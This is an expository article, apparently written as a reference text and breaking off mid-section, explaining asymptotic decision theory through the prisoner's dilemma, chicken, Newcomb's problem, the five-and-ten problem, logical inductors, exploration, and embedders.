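# The prisoner's dilemma, coordination games and predictor problems as asymptotic decision problems

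## How a game becomes a function of an agent's behaviour

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when its payoff depends partly on what it does and partly on facts it cannot change. Game theory covers the case where those facts include other agents' choices. The best-known problems in both fields involve a single choice, such as two prisoners deciding whether to betray each other, or two drivers on a collision course deciding whether to swerve. An asymptotic decision problem replaces the single choice with an endless sequence of such choices, and only the agent's behaviour or average payoff in the limit counts.

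The format developed in 2016 around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Researchers there wanted to know how a computer program should decide when it has too little time to work out what each option leads to. Often it has not worked out what another program will output, or what it will output itself. Such an agent may be badly wrong about any one choice, but if it keeps facing similar choices, one can ask whether it learns. The researchers mostly used old games to study this. Before a learning program can play an old game, however, the game has to be turned into a function that takes the agent's behaviour and returns a payoff, and there is more than one way to do that.

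### Payoff tables and what they leave open

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, the "temptation" payoff, and the cooperator gets 0, the "sucker's payoff". In a matching game, the players want only to make the same choice, whichever it is.

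| Matching | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Play B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. Going straight gives the best outcome if the other driver swerves and the worst if he does not. Swerving is safe but gives a slightly worse outcome than the best one.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
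|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, 0.8 | 0, 0 |

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the second player. It puts 1,000 dollars in a transparent box, and puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if it expects the player to take just the opaque box. The player then takes either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

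People usually read the first table column by column. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is one point better either way. *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games*, a chapter on the repeated version of the game, starts from the general agreement that rational players defect in a one-off dilemma. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing adds 1,000 dollars whatever the opaque box holds.

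That reasoning compares two rows while holding the column fixed. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, running the same program on the same input. Then the two moves always agree, so the only possible outcomes are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the opponent is instead an imperfect mimic that matches the player's move with probability q, cooperators average 3q and defectors average 4 − 3q, so cooperators do better whenever q is above two thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of correlation gives anyone a reason to cooperate, but they don't dispute the averages, which depend on q as well as on the payoffs in the table.

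In Chicken, a player facing a copy of itself earns 0.8 by swerving and 0 by going straight. If the opponent instead simulates the player and then makes its own best reply, the player earns 1 by going straight, because the opponent swerves, and 0.8 by swerving, because the opponent goes straight. Going straight is therefore the better policy against the simulator and the worse one against the copy, even though the payoff table is the same. Any formal test of an agent on Chicken has to specify how the opponent's move depends on the agent's.

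### A program that runs the agent

One way to record it is to write the whole situation as a computer program. Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treated the world as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, cut the idea down to two functions. One, `agent()`, returns an action. The other, `world()`, calls `agent()` and returns the resulting payoff. Neither takes any input, and the agent has access to the source code of both. In that style Newcomb's problem looks like this:

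```
def world():
    predicted = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if predicted == "one-box" else 0
    chosen = agent()
    return opaque if chosen == "one-box" else opaque + 1000
```

The first call to the agent is the prediction and the second is the real choice. Because the agent is deterministic, the calls return the same thing, and the program can only ever produce 1,000,000 or 1,000. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same shape, with one call for each prisoner:

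```
def world():
    mine = agent()
    theirs = agent()
    return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

The code now includes everything that the payoff table left unspecified. If the other prisoner were a stranger, a different function, `stranger()`, would represent them. An unreliable predictor would be a function that sometimes returns a different value from `agent()`.

A world program without inputs has one output, and the agent inside it takes one action, so running the program doesn't show what other actions would yield. Slepnev's agent instead searches for proofs of statements such as "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. A reader of the post asked what this added to a much simpler method, which is to replace each call to the agent in the world program with a constant, run the program once for each constant, and keep the best.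 Slepnev answered that it did not add much. The two methods differ when the world contains a second program that is written differently from the agent but provably gives the same answer, because a search for calls to the agent would miss it.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, based an objection on that case. He rewrote Newcomb's problem with the predictor as a separate function, `agent2()`, which computes the same output as the agent but may otherwise differ from it. He then rewrote the same situation as `world3(action)`, which takes the player's choice as an explicit input but still contains `agent2()`. Somebody who varies the input and leaves the rest of the code alone will find that two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more, because the prediction never changes. Nesov concluded that the statement of a problem should not specify how the outcome depends on the action, and that the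 agent should work out the dependence itself.

He called the approach ambient decision theory, or ADT, and *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* uses the abbreviation in that sense. Since 2016, ADT has also stood for asymptotic decision theory, which is what it means below. Asymptotic decision theory brings back the explicit input.

### Agents and embedders

Two characters in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrate the problem an embedder is meant to solve. Alexei plays a video game. For him the universe is a function, so he can try different inputs and pick the one that gives the most reward. Emmy plays real life, and she is part of the environment she wants to improve. Her choice is a fact about that environment and only one choice ever happens, so it is not obvious what it means for that choice to be better than the others. An embedder is an attempt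 to give Emmy a function like Alexei's, so that she can compare her options.

In this setting, an agent is a computable rule that outputs an action at each round, given the current prices of a logical inductor. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. An embedder is a sequence of functions E_1, E_2, E_3, ..., one for each round. Each function takes an agent's action or behaviour and returns a payoff between 0 and 1, possibly at random. The prisoner's dilemma fits this form once its payoffs are divided by four. Demski (2017) explains in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* that the purpose of writing the problem as a function is to make counterfactuals well defined. A counterfactual is a claim about what payoff the agent would have had if it had acted otherwise, and we can find that payoff by applying the embedder to the other action.

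Let `u` be the row player's payoff from any of the tables. The same game then gives at least these embedders:

```
against a fixed opponent:   E_t(a) = u(a, b_t)
against a copy:             E_t(a) = u(a, a)
against a predictor:        E_t(a) = u(a, prediction of a)
```

In the top line, b_t is the opponent's move at round t, which does not change when a changes. In the middle line, the same input is used for both players' moves. The bottom line lies between these two, at a point that depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs and a predictor that is right nine times in ten and plays the move it predicts, the two simplest agents do as follows.

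| Embedder | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent who cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed opponent who defects | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor, right 90% of the time | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Nesov's worry now applies to the person who writes the embedder rather than to the agent. His `world3` uses the top line in a situation that calls for the bottom one. The format does not prevent that mistake, and playing against the actual opponent may not reveal it. Demski describes three candidate embedders for a single game of chicken between identical agents. All three return the true payoff for the real agent, but they give different payoffs for strategies it did not use, and nobody observes what those strategies would have earned.

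An embedder may take as input either a bare action, such as "swerve", or the whole agent, meaning the program that produces the action. The fixed-opponent and copy embedders work with either. A predictor needs a program to predict, so its embedder most naturally takes an agent, even if only the trivial one that always plays the same move. If two different agents act alike, only a function of agents can give them different payoffs, for instance when the opponent reads the player's code and treats a driver who can never swerve differently from one who merely never does. Definitions differ on whether such a function still counts as a fair problem. The original version of asymptotic decision theory excluded it with a continuity condition, which requires that if the actions of two agents grow ever closer, so must their payoffs.

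In the original version, an agent could output a probability distribution over actions, as if it had a perfect source of randomness. In a 2018 rewrite, the agent outputs a definite action, which may be "consult the random number generator in the environment", because real sources of randomness can be correlated with other things. In chicken, two copies of an agent that each flip their own fair coin land in the four cells equally often and average 0.65, while two copies that read the same coin either both swerve or both crash, and average 0.4.

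### What the index counts

The index t numbers separate problems. Round 7, for example, is a new prisoner's dilemma with its own payoff function E_7, and the agent's action in that round affects only that round's payoff. The opponent may change from round to round, and in many of the interesting cases it gets stronger. A predictor at round t may have t steps of computation, far more than t, or exactly as many as the agent has. The agent also gets stronger, since its logical inductor has run for t steps by round t.

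Replacing one question with a sequence of questions is slightly older than its use in decision theory. Scott Garrabrant explained the approach in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, while working on how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has no time to check. There is no clean way to say whether a machine quickly arrives at the right probability for a single, very distant digit of a number, because it could have the right value built in or hit on it by luck. So Garrabrant asked whether the machine's probabilities converge to the right value along a list of ever more distant digits, with more time for each. Agents can be studied in the same way. A program with limited time will always meet some problem that defeats it, and a program that gets one problem right may have been lucky, but one can prove theorems about its behaviour along an infinite sequence of problems.

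This differs from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly and each cares about its total payoff. A player there can cooperate now to keep the other cooperating later, or punish each defection by defecting in turn. If the number of rounds is finite and known, an argument called backward induction removes these threats. Both players defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning then applies to the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games* traces this argument to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957. An asymptotic problem has no last round from which the argument could start. The agent also can't make deliberate threats, because it optimises each choice separately. People working on the theory consider this one of its limitations, because a general environment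 rewards plans that span many steps.

The past still matters, because the agents learn from it. If the opponent is also a learning program, a long record of defection will raise the probability it gives to the next defection, and it may change its move in response. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* shows that agents built on logical inductors, playing what is formally a one-shot game, tend towards a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player, knowing only its own assigned move, would gain by switching. The reason is the same as for players who react to each other's earlier moves in a repeated game, and the proof adapts a 1997 result about such players. The "kinda" in the title partly reflects differences in strength. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, a much stronger inductor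 can simulate which move the weaker one will rate highest, so the result about equally matched learners no longer carries over directly.

### Dominance in the limit

Comparing agents across endless sequences takes a rule. An agent a dominates an agent b on an embedder E if its average payoff is at least as high in the limit:

```
lim sup (t → ∞)   (1/t) · Σ (i = 1 to t) [ E_i(b) − E_i(a) ]   ≤   0
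```

The term in brackets is the amount by which b beats a in round i. Adding these amounts up to round t and dividing by t gives b's average lead. The limit superior is the highest level to which that average keeps returning as t grows. If that level is zero or below, a dominates b. Many authors say instead that a has sublinear regret relative to b, meaning that a's total shortfall may grow for ever, so long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In game theory, "dominance" usually means that an action is better in every column of a payoff table, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma.

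The agent that always defects dominates the agent that always cooperates on the fixed-opponent embedders above, but is dominated by it on the copy embedder. Both results follow immediately because the dominant agent's lead is the same in every round.

Losses over a finite number of rounds do not affect an agent's limiting average payoff. Suppose a predictor plays whatever it predicts, expects defection from every agent for the first million rounds, and predicts correctly after that. During the first million rounds, a constant cooperator earns nothing while a constant defector earns 1 per round. After that, the cooperator earns 2 more per round than the defector, so it catches up at round 1,500,000 and therefore dominates. Mistakes can even continue forever without affecting the limit if they become rare enough. An agent that loses one point on each of rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost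 1,000 points after a million rounds, which is an average of 0.001 per round and falling. But mistakes at a steady rate, such as taking a bad action on one round in every hundred to find out what happens, permanently lower the average.

The definition also doesn't guarantee any speed of convergence. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (Diffractor, 2018) proves a sublinear regret result for one version of asymptotic decision theory, but notes that one of the convergences the result relies on might be slower than any computable rate. For a practical system, convergence that slow would be no better than none. Limit results in this field are defended mostly as a way to find flaws in agents. If an agent still loses after infinitely many tries at the same kind of problem, it has a flaw that more experience will not fix.

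The choice of rival matters as much as the limit. Diffractor measured regret against an agent that already has the correct embedder and plays the listed strategy with the highest expected payoff in it. A commenter replied that this rival can be a poor player, since it takes both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and that the original theory's comparison with agents in general was more relevant. The objection seems right, because doing as well as a bad benchmark proves little, and the formula is the same whether b is a good benchmark or a bad one.

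### Logical inductors

Every agent here bases its forecasts on a logical inductor, so they are subject to the inductor's limits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines these probabilities over time. The sentences include open conjectures, claims about what a long-running program will output, and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities. Since agents and opponents are programs, the sentences also include "the opponent cooperates at round 50" and "I cooperate at round 50".

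The construction imitates a market. The probability of a sentence is its price, and a share in the sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes a deductive process that runs alongside the market, comparable to a community of mathematicians who publish proofs one after another. Traders are efficiently computable strategies for buying and selling at the posted prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without bound while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

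*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves from this condition that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and its wealth would grow without limit. Convergence of a single price is of little help in decision problems, because each round t brings a new sentence and the agent has to act on its price straight away. But the condition also ensures that inductors learn patterns across sequences of sentences, which does help. If the opponent cooperates in every even-numbered round, the inductor comes to give a high probability to "the opponent cooperates at round t" for even t, often long before it could run the opponent's program and check. MIRI calls this outpacing deduction. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

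The inductor assigns prices to sentences, but payoffs are numbers, so the agent also needs expectations. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, defined by a computation that may not have finished, the expectation is the average price of the sentences "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/n", ..., "X is greater than (n − 1)/n". If n = 4 and the true payoff is 0.75, the sentences for 0, 0.25 and 0.5 are true and the one for 0.75 is false. Once the prices of the true sentences are close to 1 and the price of the false one is close to 0, the average is close to 3/4. A larger n gives a finer estimate. The inductor can therefore estimate E_t(a), the payoff of agent a in the embedder at round t, even if computing it exactly would take far longer than the agent has.

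The last ingredient is feedback. After each round, the deductive process reveals a small interval around the payoff the agent received. It doesn't reveal the exact payoff, because that might have endlessly many digits, and bets on it would never pay out. Traders who forecast the payoff badly therefore lose money promptly. Suppose the real payoffs come from running some embedder on the agent, with fresh random bits each time. Then the inductor's expectation for the embedder's output on the agent and its expectation for the agent's payoff that round must approach each other, since otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper of the two and sell the more expensive one round after round.

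Feedback of this sort covers only the action the agent took. An embedder partly fills the gap. Because it is an explicit function, the inductor can eventually determine what it returns for other inputs. A claim such as "in this embedder, the constant cooperator would have earned 3 at round 50" is therefore either true or false, and traders can bet on it. But the claim is about the embedder, and it holds for the opponent only if the embedder is the right one.

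### How the proposal developed

The idea of logical inductors dates from early 2016, and Garrabrant and colleagues submitted the paper on 12 September that year. Almost at once, researchers at MIRI tried the obvious decision procedure, which takes the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it and tries the others on rare rounds. Asymptotic decision theory followed in late 2016 as an attempt to do better using embedders. According to later posts and comments, some by a researcher who helped invent the theory, its original paper stated its optimality results under several restrictions. The embedders had to be continuous. Every strategy on the agent's list had to settle on one distribution over actions, and every embedder had to settle on one payoff when given an agent that settles. Together these conditions exclude most games one might want to write down, including predicting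 a given sequence of bits.

In a 2017 critique, Demski credited the theory with solving a hard version of Newcomb's problem but argued that two agents using it would crash into each other in chicken. People largely put the theory aside because of this argument. On 27 September 2018, a forum contributor who writes as Diffractor published a reworked version, with fewer restrictions and with embedders that take actions, and disputed the claim that the agents would crash. The regret theorem in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* followed in October. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which Demski later co-wrote, gives a different account of agents that face one decision problem after another and cannot compute all the consequences.

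## Choosing between five and ten dollars: the procedures under test

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. There is no opponent or predictor, and ten is plainly the better choice. The problem is still a useful test, because an agent that reasons about its own choice can keep taking the five forever.

In the asymptotic version, the agent chooses between the same two bills every round. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) states the problem and the most obvious agent for it in symbols. A_n is the amount taken at round n, and U_n is the payoff, divided by ten to keep it between 0 and 1. Exp_n is the logical inductor's expectation at that round, and the vertical bar means "given that".

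```
U_n = A_n / 10

A_n = 5    if  Exp_n(U_n | A_n = 5)  >  Exp_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10   otherwise
```

The agent takes the five only if the expected payoff given the five is strictly higher than given the ten. Garrabrant showed that for some logical inductors A_n tends to 5, not to 10 as one would hope.

### A bet that never settles

The failure depends on how a trader bets on a conditional. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs 0.02 a share, and "the agent takes the ten and receives 1" costs 0.01. A trader who expects the ten to pay badly can sell one share of the second sentence for 0.01 and use the money to buy half a share of the first. If the agent takes the five, both sentences are false and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the ten and receives 1, the trader owes 1, collects 0.5, and loses 0.5. Together, the two trades are a bet on what the ten would pay, and the bet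 is void unless the agent takes the ten.

Garrabrant's inductor starts with one trader holding most of the wealth. This trader spends it on conditional bets that keep the expected payoff at about 0.5 given the five and about 0 given the ten. The agent compares the two numbers and takes the five. The trader's bets about the five were accurate, and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same at the next round. Other traders may bet that the ten pays 1, but they have too little money to move the price much, and their bets are void as well. (If the results of a round arrive late, the trader can use the same trick on a sparser set of rounds.)

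None of this breaks the rule that defines a logical inductor, because nobody can make money from a wrong conditional price when the condition never comes true.

A reader of the post asked whether it would help to make the market assign each action at least some small probability. Sam Eisenstat, who also works on logical inductors, replied that this would not be enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten. He also defended using such an unfavourable starting point, on the grounds that the dynamics of an inductor are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often study worst cases instead. He expected the problems they find that way to correspond to real ones.

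Eisenstat also pointed out that five-and-ten itself has an easy solution, because "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof. An inductor that gave probability 1 to everything already proved, and kept its prices consistent with elementary logic, would get this problem right. The example represents harder problems, where the agent has too little computing power to prove what an action leads to and has to generalise from experience. The void bets matter in those problems because the agent gets no experience of the action it doesn't take.

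The difficulty is older than logical inductors. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, considered a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An accurate enough description of that world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, so probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Methods that search for proofs have a similar problem. If a program always outputs "Low", one can prove that it never outputs "Medium". The statement "if it outputs Medium, the best possible outcome follows" is then provable too, because a false premise implies anything. A search for the option with the best provable outcome may therefore recommend Medium for no good reason. One remedy for such agents is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent take any action that it proves it will not take.

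### Exploration and its two costs

Logical inductor decision theory, or LIDT, applies a similar remedy to probabilities. It takes the action with the highest payoff conditional on taking it, but on rare rounds it explores. For a small number ε, the agent becomes:

```
A_n = 5    if  P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε
      10   if  P_n(A_n = 10) < ε
      5    if  Exp_n(U_n | A_n = 5)  >  Exp_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10   otherwise
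```

The agent tries these lines in order, and P_n is the inductor's probability at round n. If the agent habitually takes the five, the inductor learns the habit, and its probability that the agent takes the ten falls towards zero. Once that probability drops below ε, the second line applies and the agent takes the ten. The inductor cannot learn to predict this exploration with confidence, even though the agent has no source of randomness, because a confident prediction that the agent will not take an action makes the agent take it.

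The rich trader now loses its bet each time the agent explores the ten and receives 1, until it can no longer afford to hold the price down. Garrabrant reports that this agent does converge to taking the ten on all but a fraction ε of rounds.

Those remaining rounds are the first drawback. With ε at 0.01, the agent averages about 0.995 per round instead of 1, which hardly matters when the mistake costs five dollars. Exploration matters a great deal if one of the available actions is disastrous, and an agent that makes many kinds of decision will meet such actions. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* makes exploration rarer over time, so the exploring rounds have a frequency of zero in the limit and no longer lower the average. But the agent still explores infinitely often, and a long-run average is a poor measure of the harm from an action that nobody recovers from.

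Garrabrant considered the second problem more serious. With exploration, an agent can take the ten either because it expects the ten to pay more or because the exploration line applied. These two routes can take different amounts of computing time, and one may be easier to foresee than the other. Exploring teaches the agent what the ten pays when it takes the ten unexpectedly. This makes no difference in five-and-ten, where the ten pays the same either way, but it leads LIDT to the wrong action against a predictor that cannot foresee exploration, as the next game shows.

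Soares and Fallenstein described a version of this problem earlier, with cosmic rays in place of deliberate exploration. Their agent is almost certain to take a bad action, and takes the best one only if a cosmic ray strikes its hardware. If it has taken the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. If the reset costs eight dollars in the five-and-ten problem, the agent nets only two dollars on the rare occasions when it takes the ten, so the five looks better. The conditional expectation is accurate for those occasions, but it is a poor guide to what an undamaged agent would get by choosing the ten.

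Jessica Taylor's *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) proposes a way to get the benefit of exploration without having the agent explore. She noticed that always taking the five is unstable, because as soon as the agent gives any probability to taking the ten, its estimate of what the ten pays is perfect. Her agent consults an idealised oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities. She requires the oracle's answers to be the limit of its answers in nearby situations where every action has some chance of occurring. No such situations exist near always taking the five, so her agent takes the ten every time. The idea resembles "trembling hand" equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only those patterns of play that survive small mistakes.

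Taylor later found that her method, which solves five-and-ten, can still fail on a sequence of two simple choices. She had built choices among three actions out of two choosers in a row. If the first chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second, who chooses between 1/2 and 1, the second can settle permanently on 1/2. This happens because, in the nearby situations, the first becomes more likely to pick 0 if the second picks 1. The first chooser never picks 0, but the possibility keeps the payoff at 1/2 instead of 1.

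### SADT: copying the best strategy in a given function

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) gets its counterfactuals from an embedder, the kind of function that Emmy lacks in *Embedded Agency*. SADT, the first part of ADT, assumes that someone has supplied one. It also has a finite list of strategies. It estimates what each strategy would earn in the embedder and copies the one with the highest estimate. The 2018 version of this procedure is the argmax agent:

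```
am_t(E) = the action at round t of the listed strategy a
          with the highest  Exp_t[ E_t(a_t) ]
```

Here E is the embedder and a_t is what strategy a does at round t. For five-and-ten, the embedder is E_t(a) = a/10 and the list contains "always take the five" and "always take the ten". The inductor's expectations for these two strategies approach 0.5 and 1, so the argmax agent copies "always take the ten" without needing to explore.

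The formula does not condition on the agent's action, so the rich trader's trick fails. "In this embedder, the ten pays 1" is a claim about a function, and it is true whether or not the agent ever takes the ten. A trader who bets against it loses once the deductive process has computed that 10/10 is 1.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* contrasts SADT with LIDT, which uses its own history to estimate what happens when it takes an action. LIDT is hard to analyse, and there are few theorems about when it does well. SADT clearly defines what would have happened, but it assumes that it would get another agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. This assumption is correct in five-and-ten, because the money depends only on which bill the agent takes. It is less safe when another player responds to who is choosing.

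### DDT: finding the function

The argmax agent is only as good as its embedder, and normally nobody hands an agent the correct one. DDT, the second part of ADT, works from a finite list of candidates. It drops those that disagree with observed reality and uses the most optimistic of the rest. The 2018 version of the whole theory takes three lines:

```
me      :=  the source code of this agent

R_t(E)  :=  Ind( | Exp_t[ E_t(me_t) ] − Exp_t[ U_t ] |  <  δ_t )

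ADT_t   :=  am_t(E*),  where E* is the embedder with the highest
            R_t(E) · Exp_t[ E_t(am_t(E)) ]
```

The first line lets the agent refer to itself, which a program can do by a standard construction. The second line, the reality filter, compares the payoff the embedder should return when fed the agent itself with the payoff the agent should really get. "Ind" is a yes-or-no test that can also take values in between. It is near 1 when the gap between the two payoffs is small compared with the tolerance δ_t, which shrinks towards zero over time, and it is 0 when the gap reaches or exceeds δ_t. In the third line, the agent works out how well the argmax agent would do in each embedder, multiplies that by the filter value, and picks the embedder with the highest product. It then does whatever the argmax agent for that embedder does.

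To show how the parts work together, this example divides the dollars by 20 instead of 10, which leaves room for an embedder that gives values that are too high. The agent starts with three candidates.

| Embedder | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5, with the ten |
| Too low | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25, with the five |
| Too high | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9, with the five |

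Suppose the inductor knows little at first and all three candidates pass the filter. The too-high embedder has the largest number, 0.9, so the agent takes the five and receives 0.25. As the inductor learns this, the too-high embedder fails the filter because 0.9 is too far from 0.25. The other two both return 0.25 for an agent that takes the five, so they still pass. The agent picks the accurate one because it can earn more there, takes the ten and receives 0.5. From then on the too-low embedder fails the filter, because it returns 0 for an agent that takes the ten. The too-high embedder returns 0.6 for such an agent, so it stays out once the tolerance is below 0.1.

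Optimism leads the agent to try the ten, as exploration does in LIDT. The too-low embedder contains the same false belief that the rich trader enforced, and an agent that relied on it would take the five, receive exactly the payoff it expected and never discover its mistake. The optimistic agent tries the ten because one surviving candidate assigns it a high payoff. If that candidate is wrong, the next payoffs will show it. Once the wrong candidates are eliminated, the agent has no reason to keep taking the five, whereas LIDT keeps taking it at intervals forever.

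The filter compares averages, so an embedder that overestimates the payoff from the five and underestimates the payoff from the ten could still match the real average if the agent mixed the two in the right proportion. The filter could instead rate each embedder by the agent's real payoff conditional on choosing it, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* points out that this brings back the rich trader. The trader could bet that choosing a certain embedder would turn out badly. The agent would then never choose it, so the bet would always be void. The stricter filters in that post avoid this by giving such conditional estimates little weight when the choice is improbable.

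The choice of tolerances δ_t also matters, because the definition does not specify how fast the gap closes for the correct embedder. If δ_t shrinks faster than the gap, the correct embedder fails along with the wrong ones, every product in the third line is zero, and the agent has no basis for its choice.

### What changed between 2016 and 2018

The same two-part design already existed in 2016, but it required embedders to be continuous and strategies and payoffs to converge. Continuity meant that for any ε > 0 there was some δ > 0 such that two agents whose outputs differed by less than δ in expectation got payoffs that differed by less than ε. SADT also used a softened argmax. An ordinary argmax switches abruptly between strategies when their estimated payoffs cross. The softened version copies a strategy that leads by a clear margin and mixes those that are nearly tied, so small changes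 in the estimates produce small changes in behaviour.

Five-and-ten meets all these conditions. An agent that takes the ten with probability p earns 0.5 + 0.5p on average, which changes smoothly with p, and both constant strategies have converged from the start. Guessing the next digit of an alternating sequence of zeros and ones does not meet them, because the correct strategy keeps switching and so never converges.

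In the 2018 version, embedders take single actions, so two strategies that act alike at a round automatically get the same payoff distribution. This makes the continuity condition redundant. Strategies and payoffs may keep changing forever, and the argmax is the ordinary one. The only remaining requirement is that a program can approximate the probabilities of an embedder's payoffs.

The change also widened the range of possible opponents. The 2016 results described the agent's behavior in the limit as a softness setting shrinks to zero. That limit may not be computable, so an embedder, which has to be computable, could not contain the finished agent. The 2018 agent is an ordinary program, so a game can include a copy of it or a predictor that runs it. The 2016 paper had a theorem that SADT does at least as well as every strategy on its list, though the proof has an error that the matching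 game exposes. The 2018 rewrite, however, had only a conjecture about how well ADT does, and proving a version of it required the stricter filters.

### Why the list of embedders is finite

Both versions allow only finitely many embedders, because with infinitely many an agent could go on forever pressing a button that only gives electric shocks. In one embedder, pressing the button pays 1 every time. In the second, it gives one shock and pays 1 from then on. In the third, it gives two shocks before it starts to pay, and so on without end. In one further embedder, the correct one, the button always gives shocks. An agent that trusts the most favourable embedder not yet refuted presses the button and gets a shock. This refutes the first embedder, but in the second the next press pays 1, so the agent presses again. After any number of shocks, there is still an embedder in which the next press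 pays, so the agent never stops. If there were only ten such embedders, the agent would soon refute all the favourable ones and stop pressing.

One commenter suggested borrowing from algorithms for "infinite bandits", problems in which a gambler chooses among infinitely many slot machines. The agent would subtract a penalty from each embedder's promised payoff, with larger penalties for more complex embedders. Suppose leaving the button alone has a payoff of 0.5 and the penalty for "n shocks, then payment" is 0.05 for each binary digit of n. The penalised payoff falls below 0.5 once n has eleven digits, so the agent gives up after about a thousand shocks.

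But the answer depends heavily on how one measures complexity. If the penalty is based on the length of the shortest description, "a trillion shocks, then payment" is a simple embedder, and so are others with far larger numbers. Only finitely many embedders have short descriptions, so the agent eventually stops, but it could take an astronomical number of shocks first. A penalty that rises steadily with n avoids this in the button example, but someone must first put the embedders in a sensible order.

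Another option is to keep the list finite at each round but let it grow. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* examines how this would affect its proof. Part of the proof adds up small errors over all the embedders, so if the list gains one per round, the tolerances must shrink faster than 1/t for the total error to go to zero. Another part relies on a trader who profits whenever the agent is likely to choose an embedder that clearly fails its filters. As the list grows, the trader's guaranteed profit per round shrinks, and the total may stay finite, in which case the market need not correct itself.

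Diffractor thought the largest obstacle was that the correct embedder must also pass the filter. If the list grows faster, the tolerances have to be tighter, which could cause the filter to reject the correct embedder.

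## Agent simulates predictor: Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. Gary Drescher proposed a version called "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor is weaker. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire program, but the predictor cannot run the agent's. The predictor is still accurate because it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has.

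The agent starts by simulating the predictor, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes adds 1,000 dollars, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work out, without simulating the agent, that the agent will learn the prediction, treat it as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor and took one box would have received a million.

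A predictor can be weaker than the agent and still be right about it, as programs that search for proofs show. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual foundation for mathematics, is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. Suppose the predictor uses ZFC but has time only for short proofs, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic and has time for much longer ones. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and acts on the first proof it finds. It has time to trace every step the predictor takes, so it can prove what is in the box, and it ends up taking both boxes. The predictor has a short proof in ZFC that the agent will take both boxes whichever prediction the predictor makes.

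The result changes if the two programs swap axioms and the agent, instead of the predictor, is limited to short proofs. Using ZFC, the agent can prove that a predictor relying on Peano arithmetic never proves anything false about the agent's action, so the prediction must match the action. The agent finds a proof that taking one box yields a million, and takes one box. The first agent could not reason this way because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. One could argue that an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor is right to take both boxes.

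### Why LIDT ends up with 1,000 dollars

The asymptotic version replaces proofs with prices. At each round the agent chooses action 1 (take the opaque box) or action 2 (take both). The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, and the opaque box holds an amount proportional to the inductor's confidence in action 1:

```
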